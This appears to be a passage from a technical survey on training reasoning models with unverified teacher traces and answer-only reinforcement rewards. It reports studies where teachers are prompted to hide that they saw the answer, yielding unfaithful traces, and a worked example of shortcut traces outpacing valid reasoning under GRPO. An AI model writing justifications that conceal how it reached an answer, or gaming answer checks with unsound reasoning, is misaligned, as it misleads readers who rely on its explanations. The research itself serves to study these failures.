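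Mahan and colleagues had already seen a version of the problem in 2024. A judge trained on rationales written with the verdict provided matched their best judge on comparisons like those in its training data, but did worse than the untrained model on a separate benchmark. They suspected that the rationales were too different from what the model would have written on its own.

### Repairs, corrections and sub-questions

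Newer pipelines still show the answer to the model that writes the rationale, but they limit how the model can use it. Evaluations of the three 2026 methods described here scored the students' final answers and did not measure how many of the training traces were valid.

In *Beyond the Answer*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) used questions that come with both relevant and irrelevant documents. The student model drafts a solution. If its answer is right, a teacher model tidies the reasoning without receiving the label separately. If the answer is wrong, the teacher also gets the label and repairs the draft. The teacher is prompted to treat the label as "a checking hint, not evidence" and not to invent facts to justify it. The teacher can reason from the documents rather than from the label, but the prompt can't guarantee that it will.

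A frozen copy of the student then reads the question, the documents and each candidate trace. The pipeline keeps the candidates for which the copy answers correctly, and picks the one that makes the correct answer most probable. Li and colleagues acknowledge that passing this test does not establish that a trace's steps are correct, since the copy also has the question and the documents. The repaired trace is also supposed to end with the fact that contains the answer, so the copy can often repeat the answer from there.

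The researchers compared several ways of using the same 4,000 training questions from MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several passages. They tested the student models on new MuSiQue questions and on 2Wiki, a similar dataset not used in training.

| Training data for Qwen3-8B | Questions kept | MuSiQue | 2Wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.2% | 51.6% |
| Answers without traces | 4,000 | 56.2% | 47.9% |
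| Student's own traces, filtered | 1,466 | 42.6% | 52.1% |
| The same, plus rationalization | 3,671 | 51.0% | 61.3% |
| Revised and repaired drafts | 3,691 | 58.4% | 68.6% |

The filter discarded 63% of the questions, and here the benefits of rationalization outweighed its faults. The student had plenty of room to improve, unlike the model in Lee and colleagues' main experiment, which already solved 95% of its test. Repair often failed, and 621 of the 1,625 unsuccessful drafts ended up as bare answers with no trace. To see what the successful repairs contributed, Li and colleagues replaced them with the original failed drafts, still followed by the right answer. The score on MuSiQue barely changed, at 57.7%, but the score on 2Wiki fell by 6 points to 62.6%.

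Goncharov, Vyazhev and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing*, compared explaining an answer with correcting a mistake. They used DeepSeek V4 models as teachers and took questions from MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question. The teacher either received the right option and wrote a new rationale for it, or received its own failed reasoning and continued from there. In their example of a correction, the teacher multiplies the sides of a rectangle to find its perimeter, then states that the product is the area and adds the four sides instead.

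Both prompts told the teacher to hide that it had seen the answer. The prompt for explanations also asked for the "natural uncertainty" of someone solving the question from scratch. The reasoning in such a trace may be valid, but the trace is unfaithful by design because it presents the teacher as working out an answer it had already been given.

Students trained on explanations for every question did worse than those trained on the teacher's ordinary traces, mistakes included. Training on corrections worked about as well as training on the ordinary traces, with averages across three small students of 52.5% against 51.6% when the students could reason at length, and 52.7% against 52.8% under a tighter limit. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) suggests that corrections may help so little because they tend to follow patterns of the teacher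 that the student cannot reliably reproduce. Its method keeps a correction only if the student could plausibly reach the point where the correction departs from the error.

Another approach, used in *DAIS* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), is to split a teacher rationale into sub-questions with short answers, usually two to five of them. *DAIS* used the first rationale that had the right answer and passed a check for internal consistency. In a data-protection case, the sub-questions might be who is processing the data, for what purpose and under which obligation. The student learns to answer each sub-question given the earlier ones and their answers, and separately learns to answer the original question.

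Four students averaged 58.9% accuracy on cases about the EU's AI Act with rationales divided into sub-answers, compared with 53.3% with undivided rationales. The gain on medical exam questions was only about one point. The content of the sub-answers mattered as well as the layout. When Wang and colleagues replaced the earlier answers with ones that did not match the case, one student's score on the AI Act cases fell from 48.6% to 40.0%.

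But there is no answer key for the sub-answers. They come from the teacher's rationale, so the student learns any mistake in them as correct. The check on the final answer is also weak in the legal cases, which have only three possible verdicts: permitted, prohibited or unrelated. Wang and colleagues warn that their filter may favour questions for which the teacher can produce a passing rationale, and they don't report how many it removed.

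### Does the filter help the student?

The builders of large open datasets have found surprisingly little benefit in filtering. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten et al., 2025) describes a series of such datasets. The first had 114,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1, and the team used answer matching and unit tests to remove those with wrong answers. The second mixed verified and unverified traces. Before building the third, which had 1.2 million examples, the team ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments. They typically trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on 31,600 examples and compared its scores in mathematics, code and science.

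They tried many ways to verify and filter answers, including checks by a language model and agreement among several samples, but none improved results significantly. Sampling many answers to each question did help, because it enlarged the dataset. These checks are weaker than comparing answers with trusted labels, so filtering with a good answer key could still help.

In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) used an answer key to sort traces, but also trained on the wrong-answer traces that a filter would discard. They drew 16 traces for each of 3,000 mathematics problems, of which 22,222 had right answers and 25,778 had wrong ones, and trained separate students on each set. On five mathematics benchmarks, the students trained on wrong answers reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on right answers, and 94.7% of their improvement over the untrained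 models. In science, general knowledge and code, the average difference between the two groups was about one point.

If the key is right, every trace in the second set is invalid. Yu and colleagues argue that the students mainly learn how to organise a long solution, such as by breaking a problem into parts and carrying a derivation through. They add that a local slip can spoil the answer but leave most of this structure intact. This is consistent with Puduppully and colleagues' experiment, where scrambled traces were also useful. But harder problems must be more common among the wrong answers, and practice on those may have offset some of the harm from the errors.

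Adding wrong-answer traces helped when right-answer traces were scarce. A small student model scored 20.4% when trained on 512 right-answer traces, and 26.4% when five wrong-answer traces were added for each of them. The added traces also gave it six times as much text, so the comparison doesn't show that wrong-answer traces are as good as more right-answer ones. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026) cites a finding that shuffling or deleting steps hurts students more than wrong final answers do. It also cites work by Lippmann and Yang in which students still learned more from right-answer traces than from wrong-answer ones.

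The harm from losing hard questions seems to depend on the task. Yu and colleagues found that students learned mathematics about as well from 500 problems with many traces each as from 16,000 problems with a few each. Students also improved on new problems after training only on ones they could already solve. A filter that removes many of the hard questions may therefore do little harm in mathematics. In Li and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, better traces for failed questions clearly improved accuracy on the unfamiliar dataset.

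These comparisons score only answers, so they don't show whether the filter makes a student's reasoning sounder. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) found in an audit of medical traces that errors in reasoning steps remain after filtering for correct answers.

Filtering also assumes that the developer can see the teacher's reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 shows its full trace, but some commercial models show only a summary or nothing. A summary can omit a bad step in the hidden trace or introduce a new error, and a correct final answer would not rule out either problem. *TraceForge* (2026) keeps the strong teacher's answer and generates new reasoning for it in a style native to the student's model family. The new reasoning is meant to be useful for training, not to reproduce the hidden reasoning word for word. As with rationalization, the answer exists before the reasoning, so a correct answer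 is little evidence that the new trace is valid.

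## What student models learn from unverified teacher traces

A student that imitates teacher traces may learn the claims in them or only how an expert lays out an argument. Its test score doesn't show which. To find out, researchers read the traces the student writes after training, or they deliberately corrupt the teacher's traces before training and measure how much worse the student performs.

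### Better answers and worse steps in medicine

In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues compared a student model, Qwen3-8B, before and after training on solutions written by a teacher model, DeepSeek-V3.2. The solutions were for training questions from MedQA-USMLE, a set of four-option medical exam questions. The team kept the solutions with the right answer without checking the steps.

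The training worked by the usual measures. On 1,273 test questions, accuracy rose from 72.9% to 76.3% when the student answered once, and from 74.7% to 84.4% when it wrote 64 solutions and the most common answer counted. The student's confidence also better predicted whether it was right.

The team then split one trace per question into steps and gave each step separately to a model judge, Kimi-K2.6, along with the question and the answer key. They told the judge to ignore tone and confidence and to mark only factual errors. It could also answer "uncertain", and the team left those steps out of the error rate. The share of the student's steps that contained an error rose from 30.6% before training to 50.3% afterwards.

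The teacher's traces for the same questions had an error rate of only 17.3%, so the student can't simply have copied its teacher's mistakes. Jiang and colleagues think the student learned to write like an expert without having the knowledge to get each claim right, though they don't claim to have found the full cause.

Checking answers would not have removed these errors. On the 784 questions where the student's trace reached the right option both before and after training, the error rate in those traces rose from 22.1% to 37.5%.

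The same thing happened with other capable students, with a weaker teacher and on two other medical tests. In the table, the first two rows show majority-vote accuracy, and the rest show accuracy from one answer per question.

| Student and test | Accuracy before and after | Step errors before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MedQA | 74.7% → 84.4% | 30.6% → 50.3% |
| The same, weaker teacher | 74.7% → 78.8% | 30.6% → 41.1% |
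| Qwen3-14B, MedQA | 74.6% → 80.8% | 31.5% → 37.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, MedQA | 81.8% → 84.2% | 22.8% → 30.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MedQA | 66.8% → 73.6% | 31.2% → 45.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, MedMCQA | 59.6% → 59.4% | 32.2% → 49.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, MedBullets5 | 53.4% → 57.4% | 65.5% → 78.4% |
| Mistral-7B, MedQA | 48.6% → 67.6% | 56.5% → 49.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, school science | 92.6% → 94.6% | 9.2% → 8.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 92.4% → 92.6% | 6.7% → 11.3% |

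The exact error rates depend on the judge. The main student's error rate was 9.7% before training and 17.3% after according to GLM-4-32B, and 18.2% and 26.0% according to Hunyuan-A13B. These two judges add little evidence because they gave no verdict on more than half of the steps. If all of those steps were correct, the increase would shrink to 1.6 points for one judge and 0.25 points for the other.

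Kimi's result is more robust. The error rate it found rose by about 18 points after training, whether uncertain steps count as right or wrong. On a subset of 500 questions that Kimi judged without the answer key, the rate still rose from 28.8% to 46.2%. The team also tested whether Kimi was reacting to style, since the student often wrote numbered outlines before training and smoother prose afterwards. They had the old traces rewritten as prose and the new ones as outlines, and the gap remained, with error rates of 26.1% for the old traces and 47.7% for the new ones. Kimi did both the rewriting and the judging, so this check is not fully independent.

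The only check that didn't rely on a model came from a clinical expert, who judged 150 steps without knowing which model had written them. The results imply error rates of 27.4% for the student before training, 40.7% for the student after training and 2.4% for the teacher. Most of the steps marked as errors contained medical falsehoods. One expert and 150 steps are too few to estimate the rates precisely, but they support the finding that the student's error rate rose after training.

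Accuracy improved while the steps got worse, and most of the gain came from questions that the student could almost answer already. Training turned 159 wrong majority votes into right ones and 40 right ones into wrong ones. In 123 of the 159, the right option had been the runner-up before training. On 48 questions, the right option had not appeared in any of 64 attempts before training, and it won the vote on only 7 of them afterwards. A modest shift between the top two options was enough to raise the score, and the student could make that shift without getting its other claims right. On the questions where the right option had been the runner-up, which training helped most, the step error rate rose by 10.9 points.

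Another possible explanation is that the trained student picked an option first and then wrote a justification for it. Jiang and colleagues tested this by measuring the probability the student assigned to its final choice before the trace and after each step. Before the trace, that probability averaged 0.75 in the original student and 0.64 in the trained one, which also settled on an option slightly later. If anything, the trained student's answers depended more on its traces than the original student's did, although the trained student's traces contained more errors.

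The pattern did not hold in the last three rows of the table. Mistral-7B was so weak initially that training improved both its answers and its steps, although the judge was unsure about 15% of its steps after training and almost none before. In school science, the explanations are short and closely tied to the answer, and the error rate barely changed. On GSM8K, errors increased but accuracy did not, and the teacher's traces had errors in 8.8% of steps, slightly more than the original student's.

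Jiang and colleagues conclude that the danger is greatest when checking a short answer leaves most of a long explanation unchecked, and the student can imitate the explanation but can't tell whether it is true. But the exceptions differ from the medical cases in several ways at once, so they suggest where the boundary lies but don't prove why it lies there.

### Wrong traces with right answers

The medical student models all learned from a competent teacher model's genuine attempts to reason correctly. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) tested the effect of deliberately incorrect traces. They used a program to build two training sets with the same questions and correct answers, one with correct traces and one with incorrect traces.

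One question comes from CoTemp QA, a dataset about events that overlap in time. It asks where Morus Hasratyan worked while he was also working for Haigazian University, from 1965 to 1966. The passage lists many jobs, including one at the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. The correct trace names the time relation, "during", and quotes the sentence about the museum, while an incorrect trace names a different relation and quotes a sentence about an irrelevant job. The right answer, the museum, follows both traces.

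Students learned to produce incorrect traces followed by correct answers. After training on incorrect traces, the small model Llama-3.2-1B cited a job at the Royal Air Force College Cranwell in February 1959, then correctly gave the museum as its answer.

The team also used MARCO, which pairs real search queries with long passages, and bAbI, a set of simple reading and deduction tasks. They later repeated the CoTemp QA experiment with a larger student, Llama-3.1-8B.

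| Student and test | Answers only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, CoTemp QA | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, CoTemp QA | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MARCO | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MARCO | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, bAbI | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, bAbI | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CoTemp QA | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |

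On CoTemp QA, both small students did better with incorrect traces than with correct ones. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that the students learned the layout of the traces and ignored the meaning. But in four of the other five comparisons, incorrect traces lowered accuracy by 3 to 8 points. The experiments support the conclusion that correct traces don't always produce better answers, but they don't show that the content of a trace doesn't matter.

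The results for training on answers alone weaken the test further. On CoTemp QA and bAbI, every student did at least as well without traces as with correct ones. If correct traces don't help a student, replacing them with incorrect ones should make little difference, and the student may be reading the answer straight from the passage. Traces clearly helped in only one case, Qwen3-1.7B on MARCO, where correct traces beat incorrect ones by 6 points. Even that case is doubtful, because a score of 3.4% without traces suggests that something else went wrong in training.

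The quality of the students' own traces is also hard to interpret. On CoTemp QA, Llama-3.2-1B still scored 73.6% on the check of whether it cited the right facts after training on wrong ones, compared with 79.4% after training on correct ones. Either the check was lenient or the student tended to cite the relevant facts despite its training.

### Traces that a program can check

A better test needs a task where traces clearly help and a program can verify them. iGSM, the computer-generated word problems that Puduppully and colleagues used, meets both conditions. In one problem, salt marshes contain manatees, and each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the gut). The number of manatees in each marsh is 3 more than the number of ilea in each manatee. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as there are manatees in each marsh. The question is how many organs each marsh contains.

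To keep numbers small, iGSM replaces each result with its remainder after division by 23. The reference trace has five steps:

1. Ilea in each manatee: 18.
2. Manatees in each marsh: 3 + 18 = 21.
3. Salivary glands in each manatee: 21.
4. Organs in each manatee: 21 + 18 = 39, which becomes 16.
5. Organs in each marsh: 21 × 16 = 336, which becomes 14.

The checker checks the arithmetic and the inputs of each step. It also confirms that the trace defines every quantity before using it and ends with the quantity in the question. If a student writes 21 × 16 = 15, the arithmetic check fails. If the student adds the number of manatees to the number of ilea in step 4, instead of the number of glands, the total is still 16, but the trace is invalid because the step used the wrong quantity.

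The team trained a small model from scratch on valid traces only, for problems of up to 15 operations. They tested it on 4,096 problems at each difficulty level.

| Operations | Right answers | With an invalid trace | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 | 7.5% |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 | 31.6% |

Perfect teaching material therefore did not guarantee valid traces on problems harder than those in training. Doubling the length of training hardly changed this.

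Invalid traces became far more common as the problems got harder, rising from 1% of all traces at 15 operations to 20% at 20 operations and 58% at 23. They did not become more likely to reach the right answer. At 15 operations 20 out of 49 did, and at both 20 and 23 operations 32% did. Because *b* stayed roughly constant while *p* fell, a right answer became weaker evidence that a trace was valid.

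A *b* of 0.32 is high for a question with no options to choose from, partly because of iGSM's design. With only 23 possible values, different quantities often share a value, and multiplying by zero erases any earlier mistake. At 23 operations, 384 of the 750 invalid traces passed every check on their form and arithmetic and failed only when the checker compared them with the problem. In 234 of these, the wrong quantity happened to have the right value, and in 119 a multiplication by zero erased the error. Ordinary numbers would produce fewer such coincidences, so the 31.6% is not an estimate for everyday arithmetic. Most of the other invalid traces contained something the checker could not parse, such as a symbol the student had never defined.

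Puduppully and colleagues then damaged the training traces in two ways. They scrambled a growing share of the opening sentences, as described earlier. In separate experiments, they paired each problem with a well-formed trace from a different problem. None of the resulting student models wrote a valid trace.

| Training traces | 15 operations | 20 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 98.8% | 83.3% |
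| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 98.5% | 83.9% |
| First 30% shuffled | 74.9% | 43.5% |
| First 50% shuffled | 42.9% | 18.4% |
| All shuffled | 4.8% | 1.8% |
| Swapped between problems | 19.9% | 16.5% |
| No trace | 24.7% | 18.0% |

Always answering zero would score about 15%, so several of these students had learned almost nothing that worked on longer problems. A student trained on traces with 30% of their sentences shuffled still did much better than one trained without traces, but heavier shuffling eventually eliminated the benefit.

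The student trained on swapped traces did worse than the student trained on answers alone, scoring 81.7% against 87.6% over the whole range of up to 15 operations. Both scores come mostly from short problems that a model can solve without writing anything down. Choosing swapped traces of the right length made no difference. A second training run on several of the damaged sets gave scores within five points of the first, so the large gaps in the table are unlikely to be chance.

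The students also picked up habits from their traces. Earlier researchers had noticed that models trained on iGSM calculate only the quantities they need, and had read this as a sign of planning, but it came largely from the style of the training data. Puduppully and colleagues trained a student on valid traces that calculated every quantity in the problem, needed or not. On problems with 15 operations, only 40% of the traces it wrote had no unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the student trained on concise traces.

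### Does the content of a trace matter?

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people should stop treating the text a model writes before its answer as reasoning. They accept that this text improves accuracy, but they object to the belief that it leads to the answer in a way a reader can follow and trust. When DeepSeek-R1 writes "aha", for example, they see no reason to assume a sudden realization, because the only change for the model's next step is one more word in its input.

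The best evidence in *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) comes from models trained from scratch to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. Each training trace was a log of A\*, a standard search algorithm, listing the squares it considered and their estimated distance from the goal. Models trained on paths alone solved 10.0% of new mazes of the same type. Adding the correct logs raised this to 79.9%, and adding logs from entirely different mazes raised it to 83.3%. For models trained on another type of maze, swapping the correct logs for unrelated ones raised accuracy on cave-like mazes from 62.1% to 95.4%.

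These results are hard to explain if the student benefits by learning the search procedure. Traces may instead help by providing extra computation. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so writing more tokens lets it do more before it answers, whatever the tokens mean. Puduppully and colleagues cite an experiment by Pfau and colleagues in which meaningless filler replaced reasoning with little loss in performance, but only on a task that splits into parts a model can handle in parallel.

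Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, trained the small model GPT-2 to write meaningless filler tokens before its answers to commonsense questions. Accuracy improved as the filler grew to about 11 tokens, then levelled off and declined. It never matched the accuracy achieved with real rationales.

The same team trained three small student models on three commonsense tests and found that the effect of shuffling the words in teacher rationales depended on whether the rationale came before or after the answer. With intact rationales before the answer, the students scored between 63% and 80%. With shuffled ones, they scored between 19% and 45%, well below students trained on answers alone. When the rationale came after the answer, shuffling barely changed accuracy, which stayed between 67% and 81%. A student that gives its answer first doesn't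 need to write a rationale after training. In that position, the rationale probably helps during training by drawing attention to a few words that connect the question with the answer, and those words remain after shuffling.

Shuffled words did a lot of harm while the wrong maze log did none, because a log from another maze is still a regular pattern that a model can learn to write. Valmeekam and colleagues found that swapping a small share of the logs lowered accuracy, but accuracy recovered as the share approached 100%. They infer that consistency matters more than correctness.

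Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, similarly argue that form matters, using a much larger student, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The model averaged 56.7% on four mathematics benchmarks before training and 66.3% after training on 4,618 traces with right answers. Training on traces with wrong answers gave 63.1%, and training on traces with half the digits replaced by random ones gave 64.2%. But shuffling all the reasoning steps reduced the average to 56.1%, no better than before training.

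Li and colleagues conclude that structure matters and content hardly does, but the two overlap. Shuffling the steps also makes a trace less valid, because validity depends largely on whether the steps follow from one another. Content also mattered when every digit was random. The average then fell to 2.7%, perhaps because the student learned to write random digits in its answers too. The student also knew arithmetic before training, so it could have treated scattered wrong digits as noise.

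A student model's improvement after training on traces with wrong answers is weak evidence that the content of traces is irrelevant, since much of such a trace may be sound. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that students often learned more from model-written traces with only wrong answers than from fully correct traces written by people. The paper's explanation is that the model-written text was closer to what the student would have written anyway, and that many of the steps were partly correct and reusable. In *Stepwise-Querying*, students trained on unfiltered traces did better than those trained only on traces with right answers, which fits the same explanation.

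The opposing view is that students do learn the content of a trace, and that this matters most when they have to go beyond their training. The iGSM results strongly support this view. On the longer problems, valid traces helped greatly, but swapped traces of the same form did not help at all, so neither extra computation nor a familiar layout can explain the benefit.

*Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to teach models specific algebra errors of the kind pupils make, such as a faulty way of expanding brackets. Models trained only on the wrong answers reproduced the intended error less than 30% of the time, even with as many as 1,600 examples. They learned it only from traces that showed the faulty step. A teacher that makes the same mistake every time can pass it on to the student, though random errors in a training set may cancel out.

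Mazes and word problems may give opposite results because they make different demands. Puduppully and colleagues point out that the unfamiliar mazes had a different layout but the same grid size, while the harder word problems required a longer chain of calculations, each depending on the last. A model can do only a limited number of these calculations without writing down intermediate results. The explanation is reasonable, but nobody has yet tested it by varying the two demands separately.

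An intermediate position is that traces store values the model needs, while the sentences around those values matter much less. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports that removing everything except numbers and symbols from training traces had little effect on accuracy. For multiplying two five-digit numbers, replacing the intermediate numbers with special tokens that people can't read worked better than ordinary traces. *State over Tokens* (2025) similarly proposes reading traces as the stored state of a computation, not as English prose. This position fits the results for the lightly shuffled iGSM traces, which kept most of the names and values intact, but not those for the swapped maze logs, which stored nothing about the maze being solved.

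The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Kambhampati is an author of the position paper, the maze study, the question-answering study and the iGSM study, so much of the evidence comes from one research group. The iGSM study, the most recent of these, concludes that the meaning of traces does matter for generalization. It also maintains that a trace can help a model without being a correct derivation, and no result on either side contradicts this.

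Validity matters to people who read traces, even if the student model could do without it. Bhambri and colleagues asked 100 people to rate four kinds of trace, 25 for each kind. DeepSeek-R1's long traces produced the most accurate students in most cases, but readers gave them only about 3.4 out of 5 for how easy the reasoning was to follow. The short, correct traces the program built scored above 4.5 but produced the least accurate students. The team recommends designing training traces separately from explanations for readers.

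Readers of the medical traces also cannot tell from the overall level of caution that errors have become more common. Jiang and colleagues found that the trained student used cautious words such as "may" and "likely" about as often as before, even though its error rate had risen. A cautious step was still more likely to be wrong than a confident one.

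## Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer

Filtering and imitation use traces that exist before training starts. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new traces throughout training, and the rewards in each round shape the traces it writes in the next. An answer-only reward is the same for false positives and valid traces, so it can favour sound reasoning only if sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often.

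### One update, step by step

Developers often train reasoning models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes it as the dominant algorithm for tasks whose answers a program can check. For each question, an update has four steps:

1. The model writes a group of *G* traces, each ending in an answer.
2. A program gives trace *i* a reward $R_i$ of 1 if its answer matches the key and 0 if it does not.
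3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives the trace's advantage, $A_i$.
4. Training raises the probability of every token in traces with a positive advantage and lowers it in traces with a negative one.

The third step is

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

Suppose a model makes eight attempts to simplify 16/64 and two of them end in 1/4, one by dividing the top and bottom by 16 and the other by wrongly cancelling the sixes. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so these two attempts each get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58. Training reinforces the cancelling step as much as the division. If one of the six divided correctly but then wrote 1/5 by mistake, training also penalizes its correct steps.

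The advantage depends on how the rest of the group did. If seven of the eight attempts are right, each right one gets +0.38, while the wrong one gets −2.65. If all eight are right or all are wrong, the standard deviation is zero and the group contributes nothing to training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions where nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong.

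Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, write the quantity that training tries to increase as

$$J=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\min\left[\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\right],$$

averaged over questions. Here $T_i$ is the number of tokens in trace *i*, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the new probability of token *t* divided by its probability when the model wrote the trace. The clipping keeps each update small. Once a token in a good trace has become more likely by a factor of 1 + ε, raising it further brings no gain. Many versions also penalize the model for drifting too far from its starting point. Every token in a trace has the same $A_i$, and nothing in the formula depends on whether a step is correct.

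### Why valid traces gain on average

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the best theoretical argument that this procedure favours sound reasoning. A first version appeared in June 2025, and a revised one at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. Its theorem concerns the three quantities used earlier for the answer check: the share *p* of traces that are valid, the chance *a* that a valid trace ends in the right answer, and the chance *b* that an invalid trace does.

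It has three assumptions. The main one is that *a* is greater than *b*, which the 2026 version calls the logic prior because the model is supposed to have acquired enough knowledge and logic before reinforcement learning starts. The group must also contain both right and wrong answers and be large enough for its mean and standard deviation to be close to their expected values.

The derivation is short. A valid trace earns *a* on average and an invalid one earns *b*, so the mean reward is

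$$\mu=pa+(1-p)b.$$

Subtracting this mean from each average reward gives

$$a-\mu=(1-p)(a-b),\qquad b-\mu=-p(a-b).$$

Because rewards are 0 or 1, their standard deviation is $\sigma=\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$. The average advantages are therefore

$$\frac{(1-p)(a-b)}{\sigma}\ \text{ for valid traces and }\ \frac{-p(a-b)}{\sigma}\ \text{ for invalid ones.}$$

If *a* is greater than *b*, the first is positive and the second is negative.

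Suppose a fifth of a model's traces are valid (*p* = 0.2), and that valid traces reach the correct answer 90% of the time (*a* = 0.9) and invalid ones 10% of the time (*b* = 0.1). The mean reward is 0.26 and the standard deviation is 0.44. Valid traces get an average advantage of 0.64/0.44, or about +1.46, and invalid ones get −0.16/0.44, or about −0.36. Training therefore favours the valid traces, even though they are a minority and no one has read them.

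These figures are averages. An invalid trace that reaches the right answer still gets +1.69, the same as a valid trace that reaches it. The average for invalid traces is negative because nine out of ten reach a wrong answer and get −0.59.

Wen and colleagues conclude that *p* rises with every update. This step is less certain than the algebra, because a neural network uses the same parameters for all its traces, so making one trace more likely also changes the probability of others. Wen and colleagues also note that the theorem covers only the questions used in training.

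The main assumption is often reasonable. In the physics solutions discussed earlier, *a* was 1 and *b* was 0.22. The assumption fails if the model's mistaken beliefs lead to right answers as often as sound reasoning does. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and suspect it explains why R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed languages.

### A shortcut hidden in the average

Even when the assumption holds, the theorem treats all invalid traces as one group, and some of them may pass the answer check much more often than the rest. The following example is invented and does not come from Wen and colleagues. Suppose that 20% of a model's traces are valid and 10% use a shortcut, such as recalling a memorized answer and writing unsound steps around it. The shortcut traces always pass the check, while valid traces pass only 90% of the time, perhaps because some answers in the key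 are wrong or the program cannot read the format of some correct answers. The remaining 70% are also invalid and rarely pass.

| Kind of trace | Share | Chance of a right answer | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 20% | 0.90 | +1.26 |
| Shortcut | 10% | 1.00 | +1.47 |
| Other invalid | 70% | 0.05 | −0.57 |
| All invalid | 80% | 0.17 | −0.31 |

The theorem holds here. Valid traces gain and invalid traces lose on average, but the shortcut gains more than the valid traces do.

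Suppose that each kind of trace grows or shrinks at a rate proportional to its average advantage. Valid traces and shortcuts both grow at first, at the expense of the other invalid traces. Valid traces peak at about 54% of the total, when shortcuts have reached 41%. By then the model is right 90% of the time, so valid traces do no better than average. After that, valid traces decline, and invalid traces as a whole succeed more often than valid ones. Training has then made the assumption that *a* is greater than *b* false, though it was true at the start.

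If valid traces also passed every time, they and the shortcut would become more common together, at a constant ratio of two valid traces to one shortcut trace, until every answer was right. The advantages would then vanish, with a third of the traces still invalid.

Two of the models Ren and colleagues tested did slightly better with shortcuts than without them, although some of those shortcuts were valid.

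### Counting only right answers with approved reasoning

Wen and colleagues also tested their claim on trained models. The usual measure, Pass@K, is the chance that at least one of *K* attempts gives the right answer. Yue and colleagues had earlier found that models trained by reinforcement learning are more accurate on a single attempt, but that the original models overtake them as *K* grows. They inferred that the training only makes existing solutions easier to find.

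Wen and colleagues objected that a model with hundreds of attempts can get many answers right by luck. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if its answer is right and a model judge also approves its reasoning ("CoT" stands for chain of thought). If a model makes *n* attempts, *c* of them have right answers, and the judge approves *d* of those, then

$$\text{Pass@}K=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{K}}{\binom{n}{K}},\qquad \text{CoT-Pass@}K=1-\frac{\binom{n-d}{K}}{\binom{n}{K}}.$$

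With 16 attempts, four right answers and one approved trace, Pass@4 is 73% and CoT-Pass@4 is 25%.

The team compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which other researchers had trained from it on 17,000 mathematics problems with an answer-only reward. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests, the base model caught up with the trained model on Pass@K, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was larger on the 2025 contest, which took place after the base model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorized the problems.

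The judge was meant to catch errors like those the base model made on an AIME question about rhombuses whose corners lie on a hyperbola and whose diagonals cross at the origin. The model assumed that the rhombus was a square and placed the crossing point somewhere other than the origin, but still reached the correct answer, 480.

The advantage was much smaller on two easier sets of problems, which the base model could already solve given enough attempts. Results did not improve on Minerva, which includes many physics problems. In mathematics, there was also no clear gap at large *K* when reinforcement learning started from a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces. The 2026 version adds tests on programming problems, where the trained models did improve on ordinary Pass@K. Those tests support the claim that training can extend what a model can solve, but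 they score the finished code, not the written reasoning.

Wen and colleagues then repeated the reinforcement learning themselves and checked traces during training. The share of correct answers with approved reasoning rose from the first steps. After 400 steps, the model answered most of the training questions correctly almost every time, but the median share on those questions was still only about 0.7. Every attempt in a typical group was now correct, so the advantages were zero and further training on these questions could not remove the remaining flaws.

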